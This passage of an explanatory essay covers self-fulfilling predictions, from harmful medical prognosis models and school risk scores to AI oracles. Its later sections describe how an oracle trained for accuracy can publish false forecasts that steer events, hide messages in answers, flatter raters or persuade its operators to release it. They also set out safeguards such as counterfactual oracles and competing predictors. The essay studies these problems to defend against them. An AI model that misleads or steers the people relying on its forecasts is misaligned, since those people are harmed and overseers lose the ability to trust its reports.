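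Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and point out that an observer might wrongly conclude that the AI was good at predicting people. But the prediction also determined what was in the box. People who keep finding an empty box will probably start taking the certain dollar, whatever the reason the box is empty. Study 4 had no comparison group with a random device, so it can't separate the effect of the AI's authority from this kind of learning. Learning alone is a weaker explanation for the behaviour of people whose Box B was always full. They could have gained an extra dollar in every round by taking both boxes, but about half still didn't, perhaps because each full box seemed to confirm that the AI had predicted them correctly.

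The game differs from most real decisions. The stakes were a few dollars, the participants were volunteers on a paid research website, and they could not see the prediction until they had chosen. Outside the game, people can usually see an AI's forecast and ignore it if they disagree. A hiring or credit system is more like the game because its prediction affects what a person gets, but employers and lenders also respond to what the person does later. Naito and Shirado expect an AI shown to be accurate to have a larger effect, which is plausible, though people who could check its record might also learn when to distrust it. The experiments show that mentioning an AI prediction can change some people's choices, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory.

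### Medical predictions that confirm themselves

In a hospital, the person who acts on a prediction is usually a doctor. If doctors withdraw life support because of a poor forecast, the patient's death makes the forecast look correct, as with the mortality models mentioned earlier. King and Mertens note that this can happen even when everyone understands how the forecast will be used. The patient might have died even with life support, but the doctors can no longer find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* stresses that such predictions prevent learning even when they don't change the outcome.

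When a hospital denies patients treatment because an AI model gives them a low chance of survival, retraining the model on their deaths can lower its estimates for similar patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. A model gives the patient a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. After several years of such deaths, the hospital retrains the model, which now gives similar patients no chance of survival. Even if ECMO has improved enough to save them, the hospital's records can't show this, because none of them receives it.

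#### A harmful model that looks more accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm patients and still look accurate after a hospital starts using it. Their example is radiotherapy for people with advanced cancer. Suppose a hospital has been treating all 200 of its patients, half of them with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. The numbers below are invented.

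| | 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 100 patients with fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of surviving six months | 70% | 50% |
| Survivors if all 200 get radiotherapy | 70 | 50 |
| Survivors if the hospital follows the model | 70 | 20 |

The hospital decides to treat only patients with a survival forecast above 60 per cent, to spare the rest side effects. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, and in this example it doesn't extend the lives of patients with slower-growing ones. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients radiotherapy was helping, and 30 more patients die within six months.

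Researchers often judge such models by discrimination, or how well they separate patients who survive from patients who die. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example, that measure rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups, so the model seems to have improved.

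A calibration check would reveal a problem, because the model forecast that 50 per cent of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 per cent did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. Retraining would also hide the problem. The new model would forecast 20 per cent survival, the hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy, and 20 per cent would survive. The model would then be performatively stable but still harmful.

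Good calibration is not evidence that a model helps patients. In the researchers' setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only for patients whom the treatment didn't affect. A useful model changes outcomes, so its original forecasts should no longer match them.

A useful medical model can seem to raise false alarms when doctors prevent what it predicts, just as a famine warning can seem false when it brings aid. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone. A hospital that withdrew the model because it seemed inaccurate would lose the benefit of these warnings.

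Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen doctors or hospital teams and not others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. Such trials are expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a model may be out of date by the time a trial ends. Another option is to give doctors conditional forecasts. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital would have known whom to treat if it had seen forecasts of 50 per cent with treatment and 20 per cent without. Estimating both figures requires good trial data, or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some past patients and not others.

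*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests training models with less weight on outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This works only if some patients still receive treatment despite a poor forecast.

The proofs cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations, harmful models that looked accurate appeared even when treatment effects were not unusually large. The paper uses no patient records, so it shows that a harmful model can look accurate but not how often this happens.

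#### Why nobody corrects the error

King and Mertens illustrate their point about missing error signals with a story about police captains who receive daily crime forecasts that a software bug has made random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas. The extra officers record more crime there, which makes the forecasts seem right and gives the captain no reason to look for the bug. Another captain changes only which officers patrol those areas, finds no more crime there than elsewhere, and starts asking questions. A third sends officers away from the predicted areas, records less crime than forecast, and also notices that something is wrong.

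Dividing the work between people who make predictions and people who act on them makes this worse, because the analysts can say they only predicted the crime and the captain can say it was coming anyway. The same could happen in a hospital if a model's developers never see how doctors use it. King and Mertens recommend that the two groups coordinate more closely, but observe that companies often sell predictive software as a way to keep them apart.

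### School warnings that may have changed little

A warning that a pupil will drop out succeeds if the pupil graduates. Perdomo and colleagues tested whether warnings based on Wisconsin's risk scores helped pupils graduate. Each score was an estimate of a pupil's chance of graduating on time. The system labelled pupils below about 75.5 per cent as high risk, above about 81.5 per cent as low risk, and in between as moderate risk. About 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70 per cent of high-risk pupils.

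The researchers compared pupils who scored up to one percentage point above or below a cut-off, a method like the one described earlier for hunger alerts. The education department advised schools to help high-risk pupils first, so if that help worked, it should have raised graduation rates just below the cut-off.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
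| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the results don't rule out a substantial benefit. An effect of five points would be about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The study could also have missed a benefit if counsellors looked at the scores and ignored the labels, because they would have treated pupils at 75 and 76 per cent alike.

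The system consistently underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. White pupils with scores of around 35 per cent, for example, graduated about 80 per cent of the time. Most of that 45-point difference is probably error in the model rather than an effect of the warnings, because the gap is much larger than any effect the researchers found at the cut-offs.

A randomised trial in 73 schools in the American Midwest, cited by Perdomo and colleagues, also suggests that the benefits of such systems are modest. The early warning system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

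One explanation is that schools lacked the money or guidance to help the pupils they had identified. The predictions may also have added little to what schools could already work out. Ten per cent of Wisconsin's dropouts came from five schools. Perdomo and colleagues found that someone using only information about schools and districts could choose pupils at least as suitable for extra help as those chosen using individual scores. They concluded that the state's main problem was unequal schools and neighbourhoods, which a more accurate score would not change.

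### When one system advises millions

A school counsellor acts on predictions about a few pupils at a time, whereas a navigation app can redirect thousands of drivers within minutes. Suppose 10,000 people drive to work each morning, half over a bridge and half through a tunnel. An app forecasts that the tunnel will be faster, and half of the bridge drivers who use the app switch to the tunnel. If 80 per cent of drivers on each route use the app, 2,000 switch and the tunnel gets 7,000 cars. If only 5 per cent use it, 125 switch and the tunnel gets 5,125. The forecast could be right if 125 drivers switch but wrong if 2,000 do, because the extra cars could make the tunnel slower than the bridge.

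The drivers' responses are also correlated. If the large app's 8,000 users each chose a road by tossing a coin, the number in the tunnel would usually be within about 90 of 4,000, because their choices would largely balance out. When they all follow the same forecast, an error in it can send thousands of them into the same jam.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, proposed in 2022 a way to measure how much a company can change people's behaviour:

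P = the largest value, over all f, of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

- U is the group of people, and u is one of them.
- f is a prediction rule that the company could use.
- z(u) is what the person does now, and z_f(u) is what the person would do if the company used f.
- dist measures how different those two actions are, and E averages over chance.

Performative power is therefore the largest average change in behaviour that the company could cause. In the traffic example, let dist be 1 if a driver changes road and 0 otherwise, and average it over all 10,000 drivers. One forecast from the large app makes 2,000 of them change road, so that app's power is at least 0.2. The same forecast from the small app gives a power of at least 0.0125. Either app's power could be higher, since some other forecast might make more drivers change road.

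The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Digital Platforms, Power and Work* also uses traffic as an example, and notes that a new competitor's forecasts would have less effect because fewer drivers would see them. In a theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues found that competition between two companies offering interchangeable services could reduce performative power to zero. But competition doesn't necessarily prevent jams, because ten rival apps using the same traffic data could all send drivers to the tunnel at once, even if no single company has much power. Different AI chatbots could have the same effect if they give people similar advice.

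A navigation app that sends some drivers to a bridge and others to a tunnel can prevent the jam that a single public forecast would cause. But each driver sees only their own recommendation, and can't easily tell whether it is the fastest route or one that suits the company. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a monopoly has the most performative power, meaning the ability to change users' behaviour, when it can treat each user differently.

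A powerful company can improve its forecasts by steering people as well as by learning about them. For example, the large app could always send enough cars into the tunnel to keep traffic there crawling at a predictable speed. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a company only fits its model to past data, its average loss is at most 4LP higher than if it also steered people as well as possible. P is the company's performative power, and L measures how sharply the loss can change when people's behaviour changes. A small app therefore has little to gain from steering, but a large one might gain a lot. An AI trained only for accuracy could have the same incentive to steer people.

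### How FEWS NET uses AI

FEWS NET's forecasts reach far fewer people than a navigation app's, but those people include donors who decide where to send food. Button (2026) explains in *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* that FEWS NET has long used machine learning and satellite data, and now also uses language models to search thousands of its old reports for links between the causes of hunger. Its analysts still make the projections.

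Button gives practical reasons for this. When FEWS NET tried to track herds in East Africa by satellite, the images showed no cattle because the satellites passed at noon, when the animals were sheltering under trees. A global model might also fail when something happens that is not in its training data, such as the war in Ukraine, which disrupted exports of wheat and fertiliser. FEWS NET also values its long relationships with governments and aid agencies, and wants to be able to explain each forecast to them. Button works for FEWS NET and so has an interest in defending its analysts, but a model's success in a forecasting tournament would not by itself solve any of these problems.

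In the longer term, FEWS NET hopes to combine past data, structured records of analysts' assumptions and AI reasoning in a system that guides analysts in the field. Such a system would need to allow for the effects of past aid. Suppose ten severe droughts each brought a large relief effort, and none led to famine. A model trained only on the weather and the outcomes might predict that similar droughts would be harmless. If donors believed its forecast and sent less food after the next one, a famine could follow. Records of how much aid analysts expected, and how much arrived, would help the model distinguish harmless droughts from those in which aid prevented a famine.

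## Can an AI be made to predict without steering the outcome?

In AI research, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Researchers have proposed oracles as a safer form of advanced AI, since a system that can't send money or operate machinery has fewer ways to do harm. But people act on an oracle's answers, so training it for accuracy may lead it to give answers that make events easier to predict.

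Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a story about a company that builds a forecasting machine to be as accurate as possible. People buy the shares it predicts will rise and vote according to its predictions, so its answers begin to shape events. The narrator comes to fear that this will lead to a bleak world that never changes, because such a world would be very easy to predict. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* collects similar cases, such as traders who invented polls to fool other traders. Those cases involve people rather than AI, so they don't show that a machine trained for accuracy would do the same.

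### Why a false forecast can score better

Developers could train an oracle with a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest report the best expected score if the report doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error, used in the earlier examples, is a common rule, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a bank's chance of failing this year is 0.2 + 0.4p after an oracle publishes a forecast of p. The self-consistent forecast is 1/3, because 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1/3. If q is the true chance of failure, the expected squared error is

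(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the penalty for publishing a number that differs from the event's true probability. The second part comes from the randomness of the outcome and is largest when that probability is 50%.

| Published forecast | True chance of failure | Penalty for a false number | Error from luck | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
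| 20% | 28% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 60% | 44% | 0.026 | 0.246 | 0.272 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |

The oracle scores best by publishing 0, although the bank then fails one time in five. Publishing this false number adds 0.040 to the oracle's error, but it also calms depositors and makes the bank's survival more certain, which reduces the error from chance by 0.062. This example shows, with a single forecast, the difference between learning and steering that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe.

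In this example the false forecast happens to help the depositors, because the bank is less likely to fail than after an honest one. The scoring rule rewards forecasts that make the outcome more certain, whether that outcome is survival or failure. If a weaker bank's chance of failing is 0.4 + 0.4p, the self-consistent forecast is 67 per cent, but the best-scoring forecast is 100 per cent, and publishing it raises the true chance of failure to 80 per cent.

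Another scoring rule may reduce the problem without removing it. Developers of language models use a logarithmic rule, which gives an infinitely bad score to a forecast of 0 if the event happens. Under that rule, the best-scoring forecast for the first bank is about 18 per cent, and making that forecast results in a true chance of about 27 per cent.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, people could react to forecasts in a way that leaves only one self-consistent forecast but gives a different forecast a better score. It also shows that if people's reactions are drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that the best-scoring forecast is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

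For a yes-or-no question and squared error, a little calculus shows why. If the best-scoring forecast is between 0 and 1, the expected error must be flat at that point, which means that

p − q = s(p − ½),

where s is the slope of the reaction function at p. The forecast can equal the true chance only if s is 0, so that a small change in the forecast has no effect, or if the forecast is exactly 50 per cent. Anything else would be a coincidence that the equation rules out.

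Oesterheld and colleagues also worked out how large the error can be. If the slope is never steeper than L, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most L/2. If L is below 1, that forecast differs from the self-consistent one by at most L/(2(1 − L)). The first bank, where L is 0.4, reaches both limits. The forecast of 0 is 20 percentage points below the true chance and 33 points below the self-consistent forecast.

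To see whether such errors were common, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, averaged 0.10. This shows that the problem also occurs outside carefully chosen examples, but because the reactions were invented, it doesn't show how large the errors would be with real readers.

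For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, but only if the rewards vary enormously. A forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake when the true chance is near two-thirds and only a few cents when it is near a half. An AI trained with such a rule might learn very little about events whose chance is near a half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more possible outcomes.

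Researchers disagree about whether a forecaster should aim for the lowest error or for a self-consistent forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that the model with the lowest error is typically more desirable, even if it is not self-consistent. That makes sense for a lender that only wants to lose less money. But a depositor who reads "0 per cent" wants to know how likely the bank is to fail, and a lower error doesn't help them if that number is wrong.

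### Correct forecasts with bad results

A self-consistent forecast can also lead to a very bad outcome. The researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this in *Predicting perverse donors* with a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million. The donor asks the charity to predict the donation, then replaces the cheque with one for a pound less than the prediction. Whatever the original cheque was for, the only correct prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead gives a pound more than predicted, up to a limit of £2 million, the only correct prediction is £2 million, again regardless of the original amount.

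This result depends on the donor giving a full pound more for each extra pound predicted. If the donor gave only 90 pence more, and then took off a pound, the correct prediction would be £999,990. A small quirk has an extreme effect only when people follow the forecast almost completely. Armstrong accepts that few donors behave like this, and thinks forecasts are more dangerous when they make people change their plans.

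For example, the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI predicts zero, the owner may assume disaster is coming and close the company. If it predicts £10 million, the owner may drop every project except one huge gamble, since nothing else could earn that much. Either forecast might come true because the owner believed it.

Armstrong's most extreme example is a forecast of £192,116,518,914.20. Its digits can be split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, the alphabet positions of the letters in "SUPERINT". This is a hint that the owner should build a superintelligence, which then earns exactly that amount. One reader objected that an AI trained on past events would have had no similar examples to learn from. Armstrong replied that it might learn to make such forecasts gradually, because even ordinary forecasts change people's behaviour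 a little, and the AI could learn which changes improve its accuracy. Whether it would learn this depends on how developers train it.

### Seeking influence and being selected for it

An AI might plan to influence people, or its training might favour influential answers without any planning. Imagine 100 copies of a simple oracle. Each copy publishes one fixed number every time and advises the depositors of many banks like the first bank described above. Two developers train the copies for accuracy in different ways.

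The first developer adjusts each copy's forecast every year to match the failure rate among its banks. A copy that starts at 0 moves to 20 per cent, then 28, then 31.2, and approaches the honest forecast of 33.3. The second developer deletes the least accurate copies every year and duplicates the most accurate. Copies that publish 0 gradually take over, without any plan or knowledge of banks, because their forecasts happen to make the banks' survival easier to predict. Their average error is 0.200, compared with 0.222 for the honest copies.

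Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods, like the first developer's, treat the true probabilities as fixed while adjusting the forecast. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to a self-consistent forecast. If there is more than one such forecast, the starting point determines which one they reach, as in the earlier bank example.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested the effect of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They built small simulated environments in which a learner could do better later by changing the inputs it would receive. When they added an outer layer of training that selected the most successful learners, some learners began to do this. In a simulated recommendation system, strong outer training improved performance partly by changing the users. The researchers could prevent this by moving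 learners between environments, so that when one learner made its users more predictable, another got the benefit.

Similar selection may affect real language models. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that developers who train models on human ratings reward answers for their effect on the people who rate them. They cite flattery by chatbots as an example of harmful, misaligned behaviour. This suggests that training can make a real model influence people when nobody intended it, but flattery is not a self-fulfilling forecast. Krueger and colleagues' experiments are closer to the problem, but they used simulated users. Neither the flattery example nor these experiments show how often a working AI forecaster would learn to steer events.

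Training is least likely to teach an AI to steer outcomes if developers use only questions whose answers were settled before training began. For example, an AI can't improve its score on last year's elections by influencing voters. A very capable system might still infer that some forecasts are self-fulfilling, but its training would not have rewarded it for publishing them.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

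Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed an oracle that should have no reason to influence its readers. They assumed the worst, that the oracle is far more intelligent than its operators and will talk them into releasing it if that earns a higher reward. After the oracle answers, a random device chooses between two procedures:

- Usually, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read its answer.
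- Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an "erasure".

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle gains nothing by persuading readers, because it gets its reward only when nobody reads the answer. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer, which is why the design is called a counterfactual oracle. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the design doesn't need a reward function, and that a simple system that predicts the next item in a sequence could work the same way.

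Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When investors saw a forecast, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast, the network learned to predict 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once published. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

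Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer "describes the wrong world", since anyone who reads it knows that somebody has read it. An investor who wants to know what the company will earn gets the wrong number. This matters much less for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, we want predictions of future risks to prevent what they predict. A famine agency needs to know how many people will starve if nobody hears the warning, which is what a counterfactual oracle predicts.

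If the system hides one answer in 100 and scores only the hidden ones, the operators have to ask 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and they never see those 1,000. Some may have been warnings of a disaster. The oracle is also trained only on what happens without its advice, so it can predict whether a new medical treatment will work only if doctors sometimes test the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden.

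When an answer is hidden, the operators must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question. Otherwise the first oracle's best answer is a prediction of what will happen after they read the second one's. The same problem arises if a rival company publishes its own oracle's forecasts, for example if one agency seals a famine warning and another issues the same warning that week. To prevent this, companies would have to hide their answers to the same question at the same time. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model that the AI uses for planning, so nobody has to hide a real answer. However, the answers then depend on how well the AI models a world without them, and there are no hidden cases to check that model against.

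### Limiting what the oracle can answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets the oracle choose only from a list of answers that the operators consider safe. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". An oracle that had to choose one of ten ranges of profit could not send the SUPERINT message. The operators can read every answer and score it afterwards, so no answers have to be erased.

Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers limits how much its operators can learn. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, but the operators trust an oracle to choose from only 32. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. But the combined answer might be harmful even if each half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the operators can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. The operators must also reward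 each answer separately, or a single oracle might spread a harmful message over several answers.

Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers protects well against hidden messages but only weakly against self-fulfilling forecasts, because a short answer can still steer events. If an oracle names the share that will rise most, investors may buy it and push up the price. In the bank example, limiting the oracle to "0 per cent" and "33 per cent" would leave the false answer with the better score. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. The operators need to know something about how people will react to recognise such questions.

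### Forecasts for each possible decision

Conditional forecasts, such as the earlier pair of famine forecasts with and without aid, can be correct whatever people decide. But people can check only the forecast for the action they choose, and an oracle can gain from that.

Suppose a hospital will use whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast success rate. Treatment A cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 10 per cent. If the oracle reports both numbers accurately, the hospital uses A, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.24. If it reports 5 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B, the hospital uses B, whose failure is easy to predict, and the error falls to 0.09. Nobody discovers that the figure for A was false, because no patient receives A.

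Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in "decision markets", where traders forecast the result of each available action. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with proving in 2010 that a decision-maker can't generally rely on one forecaster's conditional forecasts to choose the best action. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that honest forecasts are possible if the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen at random.

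The hospital could give a random 1 per cent of patients the treatment with the lower forecast, and the rest the treatment with the higher one. It would then divide each squared error by the probability of receiving that treatment, which multiplies errors on the rarer treatment by 100. On average, the oracle's total error would be the error for A plus the error for B, whichever treatment the hospital prefers. Honest forecasts give 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting 5 per cent for A gives 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63, so the oracle can no longer reduce its error by lying.

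This means giving some patients a treatment that doctors expect to be worse. A website can easily do the same with advertisements, but a government can't randomly start a war or withhold food from a starving region to test its forecasts. Making the random choices rarer reduces the harm but slows learning. If the hospital uses the treatment expected to be worse once in 10,000 cases, it needs about 10,000 patients to test the forecast for that treatment once.

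A decision-maker could instead let the forecaster choose the action and reward the forecaster in proportion to how good the result is. Hudson credits this solution to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. It gives the forecaster a reason to choose well, but it also gives an AI a stake in the outcome, which the designers of oracles were trying to avoid.

### Predictors that compete

Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring them against each other, so that each one's reward is its rival's error minus its own. A treatment with an uncertain result adds the same unavoidable error to both, so neither can raise its reward by steering the hospital towards a more predictable treatment.

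Suppose both predictors give the hospital the false figure of 5 per cent for treatment A and the true figure of 10 per cent for B. The hospital uses B, and they tie. If one of them switches to the true figure of 60 per cent for A, the hospital uses A. That predictor's expected error is then 0.24 and its rival's is 0.54, so it wins by 0.30. If both are honest, neither can do better by lying. The hospital can therefore always use the treatment with the highest forecast, without assigning any at random.

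Hudson also tested the method in a toy environment. There, training predictors to compete improved both their forecasts and the resulting decisions, and could remove manipulative behaviour the predictors had already learned.

The argument is weaker if the predictors make the same mistakes. Two copies of one model might both wrongly predict that treatment A won't work, and neither forecast would correct the other. If one predictor has much better information about B than its rival, it may also gain by slightly exaggerating B's success so that the hospital uses B. The method works best with predictors that are about equally well informed but make different mistakes, and such a pair may be hard to build.

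### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

The methods so far change what an oracle can gain from its answers. Other researchers want to build a predictor that has no goals. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest treating large language models as predictive models of the world. A user describes a situation and the model predicts what would follow from it, for example the text of the next paper from a future research institute. The researchers warn that this can go badly wrong if the model predicts that another AI would have written the text, because even an accurate prediction of what a dangerous AI would write could be dangerous.

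In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world from observations without acting on it. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and opportunities to act. They aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

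In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how they would train such a predictor. They would first label most of the training text as claims that somebody made. For example, the predictor would learn from "a newspaper reported that the bank is sound" and would have to estimate separately whether the bank is sound. This should make the predictor less likely to simply imitate what people write, including their goals and their lies.

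Developers would then train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happened after it published an answer. They also couldn't choose between two versions by comparing their accuracy in use, because that would repeat the second developer's mistake in the bank example. Data for later training runs could include the results of published forecasts, but only as ordinary observations.

The predictor could still estimate the effects of its own answers. For the first bank, it would estimate that publishing a failure probability of p leads to a failure rate of 0.2 + 0.4p. A separate program, which people could inspect, would then search for a value of p that equals the failure rate it leads to, about 33 per cent in this case, and publish it. Because the predictor's training doesn't depend on which number the program chooses, it creates no incentive to misstate the effects. Another part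 of the system would withhold any answer whose predicted risk of serious harm was too high.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, before training favours any of them. C measures how much training could increase that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous (R) and training made such predictors at most 100 times as common (C), the chance of getting one would be at most 1 in 10,000.

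Those numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. Both arguments are plausible, but the safety of a real system would depend on values that the theorem doesn't supply. The paper also describes what the labelling system must do but doesn't give a finished method for building it. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several predictors that affect each other.

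Competition between companies could also bring back the selection that Bengio and colleagues rule out in training. If customers choose the oracle with the best published record, one that forecasts 0 for every bank will look more accurate than one that honestly forecasts 33 per cent. Companies with honest oracles could then lose customers and close, even if no developer had trained an oracle to steer. Judging oracles on questions their answers can't affect would avoid this.

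### Choosing between several correct answers

Even an honest predictor may find several self-consistent forecasts. In the earlier bank example with three such forecasts, 5, 50 and 95 per cent were all correct. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that we would like an oracle to choose the answer that is best for humanity. But the oracle would then need to know what is good for humanity, the problem oracles were meant to avoid.

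Bengio and colleagues would leave this choice to the separate program, which would follow written rules, such as choosing the answer with the lowest predicted harm. The program would presumably publish 5 per cent, which would keep the bank open. It would still be steering the outcome, but people would have chosen the direction and could check the rule.

Heitzig would rather remove the choice by having the oracle publish a range. Suppose the bank's chance of failing is 30 per cent if nobody publishes a forecast. If the oracle published 30 per cent, the true chance would be 20. If it published 20, the true chance would be 5. If it published 5, the true chance would stay at 5, so that forecast is self-consistent. The range runs from the starting point to the self-consistent forecast that this process reaches, so the oracle would publish "5 to 30 per cent". This simple form of the rule requires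 that a higher forecast never lowers the true chance, and that people react to a range no more strongly than they would to some single number within it.

The rule leaves the oracle no choice, but the answer depends heavily on what the chance would be without a forecast. If that were 60 per cent, the rule would give a range of 60 to 95 per cent. Heitzig also offers a version that treats all self-consistent forecasts equally by including every one. For this bank it would give a range of 5 to 95 per cent, which would be of very little use to a depositor.

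Heitzig proves that such ranges exist and shows how to calculate them, but the calculation requires knowing how people would react to every range the oracle might publish. Each forecast provides evidence about only one of those reactions, because people see only the range the oracle publishes.
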